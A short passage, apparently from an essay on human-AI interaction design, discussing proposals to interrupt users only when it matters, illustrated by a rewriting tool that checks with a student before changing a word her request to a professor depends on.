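Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose adding a step only where it is likely to improve the decision, and Xiao and colleagues propose focusing people's editing on moments when a misunderstanding would be serious. A rewriting tool could correct a comma without interrupting the student and stop her only when it has changed a word that her request depends on. It would then ask whether she wants the professor's feedback or opinion, which she can answer without knowing how either word sounds to a native speaker.
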